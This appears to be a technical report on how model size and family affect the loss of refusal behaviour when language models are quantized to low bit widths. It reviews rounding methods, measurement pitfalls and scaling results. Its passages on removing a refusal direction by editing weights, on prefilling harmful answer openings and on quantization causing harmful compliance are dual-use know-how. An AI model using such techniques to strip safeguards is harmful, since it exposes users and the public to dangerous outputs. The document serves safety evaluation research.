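# How model size and model family affect the loss of refusal under low-bit quantization

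## What quantization does to a model that has been trained to refuse

Quantization stores a trained model's numbers in fewer bits. A large language model consists mostly of weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and developers usually release each weight at 16 bits. According to the documentation for llama.cpp's *quantize* tool, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which has eight billion weights, takes up about 15 GiB at 16 bits and 4.6 GiB in a common 4-bit format. The smaller copy fits on an ordinary laptop, but rounding changes almost every weight slightly. Some methods also round the activations, the intermediate values that a model computes as it processes text. Most copies that people run on their own machines have only their weights rounded, and "quantization" in this report means that unless stated otherwise. A build is one quantized copy of a model, made with a particular method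 and settings.

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and they usually test for this at full precision. Ferrara (2026), in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, complains that people then assume the result holds for the quantized build and hardly ever repeat the test. Often someone other than the developer makes that build. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, analysed five years of downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, and found that the use of quantization had grown about fivefold and that intermediaries had appeared who quantize and adapt other people's models.

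The best count of what people run comes from SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a scan for machines running Ollama (a program for local models) that had been left open to the internet. Of 175,108 such hosts, 48% had a model in the 4-bit format Q4_K_M. Of all the quantizations in the scan, 72% were 4-bit and 19% were 16-bit, which leaves about 9% for everything else, including 3-bit and 2-bit. Exposed hosts are not a random sample of users, but 4-bit results are probably relevant to far more people than 2-bit results.

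Compression does not necessarily break refusal. Ferrara tested several open models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-31B, and found that the quantized versions still refused harmful requests, though he was concerned about stereotypes in their open-ended answers. Kaya (2026) notes in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* that other audits report refusal falling, or even rising, depending on the model and the method. Understanding how these results could differ requires knowing what rounding does to a weight and what refusal depends on inside a model.

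### Rounding a group of weights

A quantizer cuts each weight matrix into small groups of neighbouring weights. For every group it stores a scale *s*, which is the size of one step, and often an offset *m*, which is the lowest value. Each weight then keeps only an integer code *q*, and the program that runs the model recovers an approximate weight from it:

ŵ = s·q + m, with q between 0 and 2^b − 1.

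With *b* bits there are 2^b possible codes, so every weight in a group must take one of sixteen values at 4 bits, eight at 3 bits and four at 2 bits.

Take a group of six weights that runs from −0.45 to 0.60. (Real groups are larger, typically 16 to 64 weights.) The range is 1.05, and the step is the range divided by 2^b − 1: 0.07 at 4 bits, 0.15 at 3 bits and 0.35 at 2 bits. Rounding each weight to the nearest available value gives this:

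| Original weight | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.45 | −0.45 | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| −0.21 | −0.24 | −0.15 | −0.10 |
| −0.04 | −0.03 | 0.00 | −0.10 |
| 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.015 | 0.035 | 0.072 |

Quantizing to 4 bits roughly preserves the relative sizes of the weights in the group, but quantizing to 2 bits rounds −0.21 and −0.04 to one value and 0.08 and 0.34 to another.

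*Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) gives the usual approximation for larger numbers of weights. If the error is equally likely to fall anywhere within half a step of zero, its variance is the step squared divided by 12, and each bit removed multiplies the variance by about four. The factor exceeds four at low bit widths because the step depends on 2^b − 1 rather than 2^b. In the example, the variance grows by a factor of 4.6 from 4 to 3 bits and 5.4 from 3 to 2. The approximation is also rough at 2 bits, where each group of weights has only four values to share.

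The most extreme weights in a group set its rounding step, so smaller groups allow finer rounding. A single outlier, a weight far larger than its neighbours, makes the rounding coarser for the rest of its group.

### Methods, formats and the bits they really use

The table uses round-to-nearest, which rounds every weight to the closest available value, regardless of its role in the model. GPTQ rounds a matrix a few columns at a time and adjusts the columns not yet rounded, so that the matrix's output on sample text changes as little as possible. AWQ uses sample text to find the weights that multiply the largest activations, and rescales them before rounding so that they lose less precision. NF4, a 4-bit format introduced with the QLoRA fine-tuning method, spaces its sixteen values most closely near zero, where most weights lie.

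GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models on ordinary hardware. Its "K" formats group weights into super-blocks of 256, each divided into smaller blocks, and save space by quantizing the blocks' scales as well as the weights. Q4_K_M stores most matrices at 4 bits and some key ones at 6, according to the *PsyLite Technical Report* (2025). Q3_K_S is the smallest and least accurate of the three 3-bit variants. Q2_K stores 2-bit codes in blocks of 16 weights, each with its own scale and minimum.

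The number in a format's name is its nominal bit width. The measured average, bits per weight, is always higher because scales and offsets also take up space. In Kaya's round-to-nearest builds, 4-bit weights came to 4.50 bits per weight in groups of 64 and 5.00 in groups of 32, which is what a 16-bit scale and a 16-bit offset per group would add. Keeping some matrices at higher precision raises the average further. A comment in the llama.cpp source file *k quants* gives the size of Q2_K blocks as 2.5625 bits per weight, but a whole Llama 3.1 8B build in Q2_K measures 3.16, by llama.cpp's own figures. The same model measures 3.64 in Q3_K_S and 4.89 in Q4_K_M. So a "2-bit" GGUF build may hold more than 3 bits per weight, and a plain round-to-nearest build at 2 bits is much harsher despite having the same label. GGUF builds mix precisions deliberately. Qwen's *llama.cpp* guide, part of the documentation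 for Alibaba's Qwen models, explains that a good mixture of types greatly lowers the error for a slight increase in size.

### Perplexity

The standard measure of the damage is perplexity, the exponential of a model's average negative log-likelihood per token on some reference text (a token is a word or a piece of one):

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) ).

Lower perplexity is better. A perplexity of 7 means that the model's predictions of the next token are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among seven equally likely tokens.

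Kurt measured the perplexity of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as 7.32 at 16 bits, 7.56 in Q4_K_M and 8.96 in Q3_K_S. Average log-likelihood per token fell by 0.03 in Q4_K_M and 0.20 in Q3_K_S, so using about one bit less per weight made the loss six times as large. Q3_K_L, which is also nominally 3-bit, had a perplexity of 7.81. The difference in perplexity between the two 3-bit formats is therefore larger than the difference between 16 bits and Q4_K_M.

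Perplexity is a poor guide to particular abilities, however. Two of Kurt's 5-bit builds, Q5_0 and Q5_K_S, had the same perplexity of 7.43, but one solved 79.1% of a set of school mathematics problems and the other 75.7%. Some of that gap may be noise, which Kurt warns about for small differences in general. Qwen's documentation also says that Wikipedia text is not a good test for models trained to follow instructions. Perplexity may also miss a loss of refusal, because it averages over every token of ordinary prose, while a refusal may depend on a handful of tokens at the start of a reply.

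### Why refusal rests on the first few tokens

Pretraining on large amounts of text produces a base model, which continues any text, harmful or not. Alignment training comes afterwards. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example replies, including refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model writes its own replies, and training raises the probability of those that a model of human preferences scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of replies without a scoring model, raising the probability of the preferred reply relative to the other.

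Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety alignment mainly changes how a reply begins. On 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The researchers then made the base model, which had no alignment training, start its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot". Its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. For the base version of Google's Gemma-7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Both base models had already learned in pretraining that text that opens with a refusal seldom goes on to comply.

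When Qi and colleagues supplied the opening tokens of a harmful answer, the aligned models' rate of harmful output rose from near zero to over 50% as the number of supplied tokens grew. They also compared aligned and base models token by token and found that their predictions on harmful answers differed most at the first few positions and much less later on. The researchers attribute this to the training data, because people who write example replies do not write ones that start to help and then refuse, and to the reward, because a model that already opens with a refusal almost never produces a bad opening that the reward could penalize.

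Qi and colleagues did not study quantization, but their account suggests that rounding error could make a model comply with a harmful request even if the model still recognizes the harm. The error only has to change the first token or two from refusing to complying, because the rest of the reply will tend to follow. The size of error needed depends on the refusal margin, which is the gap in logits (the raw scores behind token probabilities) between starting to refuse and starting to comply. Rounding error could equally push a borderline reply towards refusal.

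Shallowness can also vary with training. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard DPO with a staged version. Averaged over three models, the staged version suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO between positions 20 and 100 of a reply. Model families trained differently may therefore differ in how much refusal depends on the opening of the reply.

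### The refusal direction

A single direction in a chat model's activations can control whether it refuses. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* for 13 models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads and adds to, at the tokens just after the instruction. For each layer and token position, they subtracted the harmless average from the harmful average to get a candidate vector. They then used a separate set of instructions to pick the vector that best controlled refusal with the least effect on other behaviour. The refusal direction, r̂, is this vector scaled to unit length.

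Removing the component along r̂ from every activation, x′ = x − r̂r̂ᵀx, made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests. Adding the vector made them refuse harmless requests, such as a question about the benefits of yoga. The removal can be made permanent by replacing each matrix W that writes to the residual stream with W − r̂r̂ᵀW, which has exactly the same effect.

This last result is the most relevant to quantization, which also edits the weights. Rounding turns W into W + E, where E is the rounding error. For an input x, this changes the output by Ex, and the component of that change along the refusal direction r̂ is r̂ᵀEx. If the change had no preferred direction, this component would account for about 1/4096 of its squared length in Llama 3.1 8B, whose residual stream has 4,096 dimensions. But real rounding errors may not spread so evenly, and they accumulate over many layers, so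 this geometric estimate alone can't determine how much refusal a quantized model loses.

Arditi and colleagues' results differ between model families even without quantization. After the weight edit, Llama-2 7B complied with 22.6% of harmful requests with its default system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) and 79.9% without it. Qwen 7B complied with 79.2% and 74.8%, respectively. A comparison using only default prompts would have attributed Llama's lower compliance to its weights, when it came largely from the prompt.

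Later work suggests that refusal involves more than a single direction. According to the summary in *Minionese* (2026), a study of multilingual safety, Wollschläger and colleagues found in 2025 that cones of directions can control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for recognising harm from one for refusing. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) reports distinct directions for eleven kinds of refusal, although steering a model along any of them has much the same effect. Zhao's finding matters most here because it implies that a model can recognise a request as harmful and still answer it.

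### Two questions and four candidate explanations

At the same low bit width, quantization raises perplexity less in larger models than in small ones. Do larger models also keep more of their refusal? And why do Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma models of similar size respond differently to quantization? Both questions concern refusal loss, which is the share of harmful requests that the 16-bit model refuses (baseline refusal) minus the share that the quantized build refuses, in percentage points. A model property such as size or family is a moderator if it changes how much refusal a given quantization removes.

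Size itself may protect refusal if larger models have enough redundancy to absorb the rounding error. Model families may differ in their outliers, so that the same bit width damages some more than others. Alignment training may leave some models with a wide refusal margin and others with one narrow enough for a small error to cross. The effect may also depend on the individual quantized build, if its particular rounding error raises or lowers the refusal rate.

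More than one of these explanations could be true, but they imply different results. If model size is the cause, refusal loss should shrink steadily from the smallest to the largest model in a family when all are quantized with the same method. If outliers are the cause, methods designed to handle them should narrow the gaps between families. If alignment training is the cause, there should be gaps even between models that share the same pretrained weights. If the loss depends on the individual build, two 4-bit builds of the same model could differ as much as two families do.

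## How to tell a real size or family effect from a measurement error

Testing whether size or family is a moderator means estimating the difference between the refusal losses of two models, A and B:

D = L_A − L_B.

D depends on four measured rates, two for each model. It can be far from zero even when quantization has shifted both models equally, because the models started from different baselines, the researchers used too few prompts, or the refusal detector made more mistakes on one model than on the other. The same problems can hide a real difference.

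### Percentage points and log-odds

Suppose quantization from 16 bits lowers model A's refusal rate on harmful requests from 95% to 85% and model B's from 60% to 50%. Both lose ten points, so D is zero. But if every reply that isn't a refusal complies, compliance triples in A, from 5% to 15%, and rises by only a quarter in B, from 40% to 50%.

A third scale is the log-odds of refusal, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the refusal rate. Quantization lowers the log-odds by 1.21 for A (from 2.94 to 1.73) and by 0.41 for B (from 0.41 to 0), so on this scale A's drop is about three times as large as B's.

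Percentage points suit a practical question, since either build would refuse ten fewer requests in every hundred. Log-odds may be better for studying the mechanism. A model that always picks its most likely token will refuse roughly those prompts for which its refusal margin is above zero. If the margins across prompts follow a logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve) with the same spread in both models, lowering every margin by a fixed amount lowers the log-odds of refusal by a fixed amount, whatever the baseline refusal rate. The loss in percentage points, however, is largest for a model that refuses about 50% of prompts, because it has the most prompts with margins near zero. Real margins may not follow a logistic distribution, so log-odds are best used as a check on the result in percentage points.

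### Floors and ceilings

A model that refuses 5% of harmful requests at 16 bits can lose at most five percentage points, however badly quantization damages it. This floor effect makes weakly aligned models look robust.

A ceiling can hide refusal loss. A model that refuses 99.8% of a set of blunt requests may have margins so wide that rounding error narrows them all without pushing any below zero. It then shows no refusal loss on those prompts but may show a large loss on harder ones, such as jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request to get past refusal. Log-odds don't solve this problem, because they depend on a handful of replies near 0% or 100% and are infinite at either limit.

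Both effects can look like a size effect, because baseline refusal often varies with size. The cleanest comparison is between models with similar baselines, on prompts where both models' refusal rates have room to rise or fall.

### How many prompts a comparison needs

Suppose that the researchers in the example used 100 prompts for each of the four runs. If the runs are independent, each rate has a variance of p(1 − p)/100, and the variances add:

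SE(D) = √[(0.95·0.05 + 0.85·0.15 + 0.60·0.40 + 0.50·0.50)/100] ≈ 0.082.

The standard error is about 8 points, so a 95% interval would extend 16 points either side of the estimate. If one model lost ten points more than the other, the study would probably miss the difference. With 520 prompts per run, the standard error falls to 3.6 points, which gives about an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of ten points. Even a single rate is noisy. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the example of a model that solves half of 164 programming problems, for which the standard error is 4 points.

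Most quantization studies give the same prompts to the 16-bit model and the build, so the runs aren't independent, and a paired analysis can make use of this. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends computing differences question by question and gives the formulas. For refusal, the paired standard error of one model's loss is √[(f − d²)/n], where n is the number of prompts, f is the share of prompts whose label changes and d is the net change. If model A lost its ten points because ten of 100 labels changed, all from refusal to compliance, the standard error is 3.0 points. If 30 labels changed, 20 from refusal to compliance and 10 the other way, it is 5.4 points. If both models have the same standard error, the standard error of D is 4.2 points in the first case and 7.6 in the second.

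Pairing therefore helps a lot when few labels change, but the benefit shrinks to almost nothing as more of them change. Label changes alone are not evidence of lost refusal, since Kaya found that 8-bit builds changed the judged label on 3.0% to 10.1% of prompts without changing the overall rate.

### A detector whose errors change with the bit width

Researchers rarely read thousands of replies by hand. They usually search for phrases such as "I cannot" or ask another language model to judge each reply. Both methods misclassify some replies, and *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) works out when those mistakes matter.

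Let π be the true refusal rate. The detector's sensitivity, s, is the share of real refusals that it flags, and its specificity, c, is the share of other replies that it correctly leaves unflagged. The measured rate m is then

m = s·π + (1 − c)(1 − π).

With f for the 16-bit model and q for the quantized build, the measured change is

m_q − m_f = (s_f + c_f − 1)(π_q − π_f) + (s_q − s_f)π_q − (c_q − c_f)(1 − π_q).

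The first term is the true change multiplied by a constant. A detector with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity at both precisions has a constant of 0.7, so it would report a true ten-point loss as seven points. As long as the detector is better than chance, this kind of error can shrink an effect but can't create or reverse one. The other two terms are zero unless the detector's accuracy changes with precision. For example, if a model refuses 90% of requests both before and after quantization, but the quantized version words its refusals less conventionally and sensitivity falls from 95% to 80%, the detector will report a refusal loss of 13.5 points where there was none.

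If a refusal detector is equally accurate at every precision for each model, its errors can't create a false loss of refusal within a model, but they can create a false difference between models. Because model families word their refusals differently, the detector may measure 90% of the true loss in one family and only 50% in another. If both models' refusal rates truly fall by ten points, the measured losses are nine and five points.

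Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold*, found a similar error when they left the weights unchanged and discarded about 70% of the KV cache, the intermediate results a model stores for earlier tokens. For Qwen2.5-3B at 16 bits, keyword-detected refusal on 200 harmful prompts fell from 98.0% to 80.5%, while refusal measured by a trained classifier went from 99.0% to 99.5%. A human annotator read the 56 replies on which the two methods disagreed and agreed with the classifier on 53. Most were refusals in unusual wording. The size of the error also varied by model. With weights at 4 bits throughout, discarding the cache lowered keyword-detected refusal by 1.5 points in Qwen2.5-7B and by 57 points in Llama-3.2-3B, so a study that used only keywords would have reported a large family effect, even though Llama's classifier score stayed at 100%.

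Language-model judges also make systematic errors. *The Alignment Veto* (2025), a study of whether safety training makes models withhold cultural knowledge, used a judge that tended to mistake long, hedged, off-topic answers for refusals. These errors mainly affected one small model, FANAR-1.9B, and correcting them reduced the model's apparent effect from 20.5% to 1.9%. Even for a single build, the measured refusal rate can depend on the scoring method. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) reports a 65-point difference between keyword and judge refusal rates for a Mistral-7B build in Q4_K_M.

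### Incoherent replies at 2 bits

At 2 bits, some replies are neither refusals nor answers. In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) had five linguists label replies to 1,067 questions as safe, unsafe, ambiguous or error (gibberish or repeated text). They quantized Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 2 bits with QuIP#, a method that smooths the weights and then rounds them several at a time. Safe replies fell from 90.6% to 78.8%, while unsafe replies rose from 7.4% to 13.5% and errors from 0.7% to 6.3%. The increase in errors accounts for nearly half of the drop in safe replies.

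A scheme that labels every reply as either refusal or compliance can misclassify broken replies in either direction. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026) studies models that reuse the same layers several times. It reports that when these models run too few passes, they often produce text that stays on topic but contains nothing useful, and that a safety judge can count this text as harmful compliance. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) describes the opposite error, in which a model that endlessly repeats a refusal phrase is counted as refusing.

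Counting incoherent replies as lost refusals distorts size comparisons in particular, because small models become incoherent more easily at 2 bits. For example, a small and a large model might each refuse 90% of harmful requests and comply with 10% before quantization. Afterward, the small one might refuse 50%, comply with 10% and produce nonsense for 40%, while the large one refuses 75% and complies with 25%. Refusal has fallen by 40 points in the small model and 15 in the large one, but only the large one complies with more harmful requests than before. *Running Fewer Loops* scores only the coherent replies and reports what share of all replies they make up. Scored this way, the small model refuses 83%, though the prompts that still get coherent replies may not be typical of the rest. Reporting refusal, harmful compliance and incoherence as shares of all prompts avoids this problem.

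### Eight models under two billion parameters

Abbas and colleagues tested eight instruction-tuned models from five families, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. They ran each model at 16 bits, in the 4-bit format NF4, and with LLM.int8(), an 8-bit method that rounds activations as well as weights. They used the 520 harmful instructions in AdvBench, a widely used public set, and limited replies to 64 tokens.

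The first detector searched the opening 200 characters of each reply for 30 refusal phrases. Two people labelled 100 replies, 90 of them from AdvBench, without knowing which model or precision had produced them, and settled their disagreements. The detector had found only a third of the refusals among the AdvBench replies. Replies from one model family spelled "can't" with a curly apostrophe, which the phrase list lacked, and some refusals began after a long preamble. The researchers had deliberately included 20 such cases, and the detector found 60% of the refusals outside them. A corrected version that handles both problems found 80% of the refusals, and 80% of the replies it flagged were refusals.

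To estimate the effect over all models, the researchers sorted every reply into four cells by whether the corrected detector flagged it as a refusal and whether Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, flagged it as safe. They used the human labels to find the share of true refusals and of harmful compliance in each cell. They then weighted those shares by the number of replies in each cell at each precision to get a human-calibrated rate.

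At NF4, the corrected detector measured a 4.7-point drop in refusal, pooled over the eight models. The human-calibrated drop was 3.6 points (63.6% to 60.0%), and harmful compliance rose by 2.6 points (28.0% to 30.6%). About 1.1 points of the measured drop were therefore detector error, 2.6 became harmful compliance, and 1.0 became replies that neither refused nor did harm.

The 95% interval for the rise in harmful compliance, 1.7 to 3.5 points, looks too narrow. The calculation assumes that the human-labelled shares within a cell are the same at every precision, which rules out much of the changing error that the formula describes. If the share of harmful replies within each cell were 2.6 points lower at NF4 than at 16 bits, there would be no rise. There are too few human labels to test this. The shift within cells estimated from them is 4.9 points, with an interval from −23 to 31. The evidence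 that harmful compliance rose is stronger than the evidence for how much it rose. When replies were scored with WildGuard, a larger classifier that found 95% of the refusals in the human sample, refusal fell by 4.2 points and harmful replies rose by 3.9 points.

The human calibration applies only to the pooled result. The figures below are the corrected detector's results for each model, and the NF4 rates and log-odds can be calculated from them. A negative loss means the build refused more.

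| Model | Refusal at 16 bits (%) | Refusal at NF4 (%) | Refusal loss (points) | Labels changed (%) | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 4.8 | 0.8 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 1.87 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 14.4 | 4.6 | 9.8 | 11.0 | 1.25 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 63.1 | 44.6 | 18.5 | 28.1 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 91.5 | 92.5 | −1.0 | 5.2 | −0.13 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 99.8 | 99.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.62 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 90.6 | 84.4 | 6.2 | 17.7 | 0.57 |
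| Llama-3.2-1B | 98.3 | 97.9 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.20 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 1.2 | 2.3 | −1.2 | 2.7 | −0.70 |

The losses of refusal in Gemma-3-1B and the three SmolLM2 models were statistically significant, and the changes in the other four models were not. WildGuard and the detector showed the same direction of change in all eight models. By WildGuard's labels, harmful replies also rose significantly in the same four models, although the drop in refusal for SmolLM2-135M was not significant.

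With LLM.int8(), only SmolLM2-1.7B's refusal rate changed significantly, rising 10.2 points above its 16-bit level. The same model therefore refused more often with one method and less often with the other. Individual 8-bit labels also depended on which prompts shared a batch. Shuffling the batches changed 35 of SmolLM2-1.7B's 520 labels at 8 bits, but only one at 16 bits. The rise in refusals persisted after shuffling, at 9.2 points in one order and 10.0 in the other.

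### Whether baselines explain the SmolLM2 results

Within SmolLM2, non-refusal rose by 4.0 points at 135M, 9.8 at 360M and 18.5 at 1.7B. Taken at face value, these results show that larger models lost more refusal, which is the opposite of the pattern for perplexity. Sampling error is unlikely to explain this, because the paired formula gives standard errors of 0.9, 1.4 and 2.2 points, and each step up in size increased the loss by more than three standard errors of the difference.

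However, the baselines could easily have produced that order. SmolLM2-135M refused only 4.8% of the requests at 16 bits and the 360M model only 14.4%, so neither could have lost 18.5 points. If quantization had lowered the log-odds of refusal by exactly 1 in all three models, size would have had no effect, but the losses would still have been 3.0, 8.6 and 24.5 points, in the same order as the real ones.

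The order reverses on other scales. From smallest to largest, the models lost 84%, 68% and 29% of their original refusals, and the log-odds of refusal fell by 1.87, 1.25 and 0.75. Larger models kept more by these measures, but this isn't strong evidence that size protects refusal either. The 135M figure rests on 25 flagged replies falling to four, and some of those 25 were probably not refusals, because the detector is imperfect. The baseline refusal rate also ranges from 5% to 63% across the family, so we can't separate the effect of size from that of baseline on any scale.

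Qwen2.5-1.5B shows the opposite problem. It failed to refuse one AdvBench request before quantization and five after, a loss of 0.8 points. In log-odds, this is a fall of 1.62, twice that of SmolLM2-1.7B, which failed to refuse 96 more requests after quantization than before. AdvBench was too easy for Qwen2.5-1.5B to refuse, so it couldn't show a change that appeared on other prompts. Abbas and colleagues also used the 250 safe prompts of XSTest, which resemble dangerous requests. On these, NF4 lowered the model's refusal rate by 15.2 points, based on WildGuard's labels. Qwen2.5-0.5B's refusal rate on the same prompts rose by 22.4 points, so even two sizes from one family moved in opposite directions.

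The most informative pair in the table is probably Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-0.5B, which refused 90.6% and 91.5% of the requests at 16 bits. Under NF4, Gemma's refusal rate fell 6.2 points and Qwen's rose 1.0. This gap of about seven points has a standard error of roughly two, and the one-point difference in baselines can't account for it. The models also differ in size, but the larger one lost more, so a protective effect of size wouldn't explain the gap. The gap could still come from the particular NF4 builds, since the study made only one for each model.

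## Why larger models lose less perplexity at low bit widths

Gemma-3-1B lost more refusal under quantization than a Qwen model half its size. This is surprising only because quantization usually degrades larger models less on other measures, mainly perplexity and benchmark accuracy.

A convenient measure here is added loss, δ, the increase in a model's average negative log-likelihood per token after quantization. Quantization multiplies perplexity by e^δ, so the δ of 0.03 that Kurt measured for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in Q4_K_M means perplexity rose by about 3%.

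### Results by size at 4, 3 and 2 bits

Early work examined how best to use a fixed amount of memory. A model with 60 billion parameters at 4 bits takes up as much space as one with 30 billion at 8 bits. *The case for 4-bit precision* (Dettmers and Zettlemoyer, 2022) compared the accuracy of such options in more than 35,000 experiments on models with 19 million to 176 billion parameters, including the OPT, BLOOM, Pythia and GPT-2 families. Four bits was the best choice in almost every case, and this hardly varied with model size.

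With simple rounding to 3 bits, the largest OPT and Pythia models did little better than chance, while BLOOM and GPT-2 stayed stable. Dettmers and Zettlemoyer linked the failures to outliers that appear as models grow.

Later methods give a more regular picture. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, quantized five sizes of Qwen3 with GPTQ and tested them on benchmarks of common sense, knowledge and reasoning. They report retention, the share of the 16-bit model's above-chance accuracy that a build keeps:

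retention = 100 · (A_q − A_r) / (A_f − A_r),

where A_f is the accuracy of the 16-bit model, A_q that of the build and A_r that of random guessing.

| Bit width | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 70.8 | 80.7 | 95.4 | 95.9 | 98.1 |
| 3 bits | 30.6 | 44.2 | 72.4 | 81.2 | 87.9 |
| 2 bits | 6.3 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 8.4 |

The gap between the smallest and largest model is 27 points at 4 bits and 57 at 3 bits. At 2 bits, no model keeps a tenth of its accuracy, and the size advantage is gone. In 3-bit GPTQ results cited in the same paper, average accuracy fell from 73.7% to 59.2% for the 8B Llama 3.1 chat model, but only from 79.0% to 77.0% for the 70B one.

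The benefit of model size depends on the quantization method. With round-to-nearest at 3 bits, Llama-2-7B kept 60.0% of its accuracy and Llama-2-13B kept 75.7%. With SPQR, which keeps the most sensitive weights at higher precision, they kept 89.2% and 91.6%. SPQR cut the gap from 16 points to about two, so part of the larger model's advantage is that it tolerates crude rounding better.

The uniform failure at 2 bits also depends on the method, and with some methods size can still matter. *ThinkBit* (2026) reports scores on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, for published 2-bit GGUF builds of Qwen3: 1.0 at 1.7B, 35.2 at 8B and 85.2 at 14B. Larger models are also better at mathematics before quantization, but that can't explain the score of 1.0, because a 1.7B model trained in the same paper to work with 2-bit weights scored 73.0. *Beyond 4 bits* (2026) tests a method that rounds groups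 of weights together and then briefly retrains the model. Its 2-bit models averaged 63% to 68% on question-answering tests.

### A formula for added loss

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, tried to predict added loss from a model's size and training. They trained models with 30 to 220 million parameters on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens, quantized them with GPTQ, and fitted

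δ = C_T · (D^γ_D / N^γ_N) · e^(−P/γ_post).

N is the number of parameters, excluding the embeddings that turn tokens into vectors. D is the number of training tokens, and P is the number of bits per weight after quantization. The other symbols are positive constants fitted to the data. C_T sets the overall scale, and the three γs set how quickly the added loss changes with tokens, parameters and bits. The published values are γ_D = 0.5068, γ_N = 0.3439 and γ_post = 0.5907.

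Bit width has by far the strongest effect on δ. Removing one bit multiplies δ by e^(1/0.5907), or about 5.4, which is close to the growth in the variance of the rounding error in the earlier six-weight example. Such a match is plausible if training has left the weights near a minimum of the loss, where the loss rises with the square of a small displacement.

The number of parameters, N, affects δ less than the number of training tokens, D, does. Doubling N while holding D fixed multiplies δ by 2^−0.3439, a reduction of 21%, while doubling D alone raises δ by 42%. Developers often train larger models on more text, and doubling both N and D raises δ by 12%. When N doubles, an increase in D of more than about 60% is enough to cancel the benefit.

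Ouyang and colleagues (2024), in *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs*, reached a similar formula using Pythia, a suite of open models whose developers released copies saved throughout training. They took 20 of these checkpoints for each of six sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, and quantized them with GPTQ to 4, 3 and 2 bits. At 3 bits the 12B model had almost no added loss until it had seen about 100 billion tokens, while the 160M and 1B models deteriorated much earlier. Their fit is

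δ = 0.017 · D^0.5251 / (N^0.2261 · P^5.4967).

The two sets of exponents imply these changes in added loss:

| Change in training | Kumar and colleagues | Ouyang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the parameters | −21% | −15% |
| Twice the tokens | +42% | +44% |
| Twice the parameters and tokens | +12% | +23% |

The formulas differ more on the effect of bit width. In Kumar and colleagues' exponential, removing a bit always multiplies added loss by 5.4. In Ouyang and colleagues' power law, going from 4 to 3 bits multiplies it by 4.9, and going from 3 to 2 multiplies it by 9.3.

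Neither formula gives reliable absolute values for today's models. Kumar and colleagues put Llama-3-8B's training at about 2,000 tokens per parameter, or 16 trillion tokens. For such a model, Ouyang and colleagues' formula predicts an added loss of about 0.4 at 4 bits, and 0.14 at the 4.89 bits per weight that Q4_K_M actually uses. Kurt measured 0.03 for the nearly identical Llama 3.1. The quantization methods differ, but the prediction is also an extrapolation from models trained on about 200 billion tokens. Kumar and colleagues warn that their constants are unlikely to be useful elsewhere and that the trends are the real finding.

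### Tokens per parameter as a rival to size

The first formula can be rearranged to separate size from the amount of training each parameter has had:

D^0.5068 / N^0.3439 = (D/N)^0.5068 · N^0.1629.

The exponent on N is now positive, so at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, a larger model has slightly more added loss. In this formula, greater size reduces the added loss only by lowering that ratio when the amount of training text stays the same. Ouyang and colleagues' exponents give the same result.

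This makes comparisons within a model family hard to interpret. Developers often train every size on similar data, and Kumar and colleagues give Llama 3 and Gemma 2 as examples. If Llama 3's 8B model saw 2,000 tokens per parameter, its 70B model saw about 230. The exponents from Kumar and colleagues then predict a little under half as much added loss for the 70B model, but the comparison can't separate the effect of size from the effect of fewer training tokens per parameter.

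Kumar and colleagues suggest that longer training packs more information into each weight, so the same rounding error destroys more of it. Ouyang and colleagues found that weights move a lot between checkpoints early in training but barely move late in training. Rounding therefore displaces early weights no further than recent training did, but it can push late weights well outside their recent range.

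The pattern also appears when models train with simulated quantization instead of being quantized afterward. *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training* (2025) reports that the error from simulating 4-bit weights and activations falls with model size and rises with the number of training tokens.

### The learning rate near the end of training

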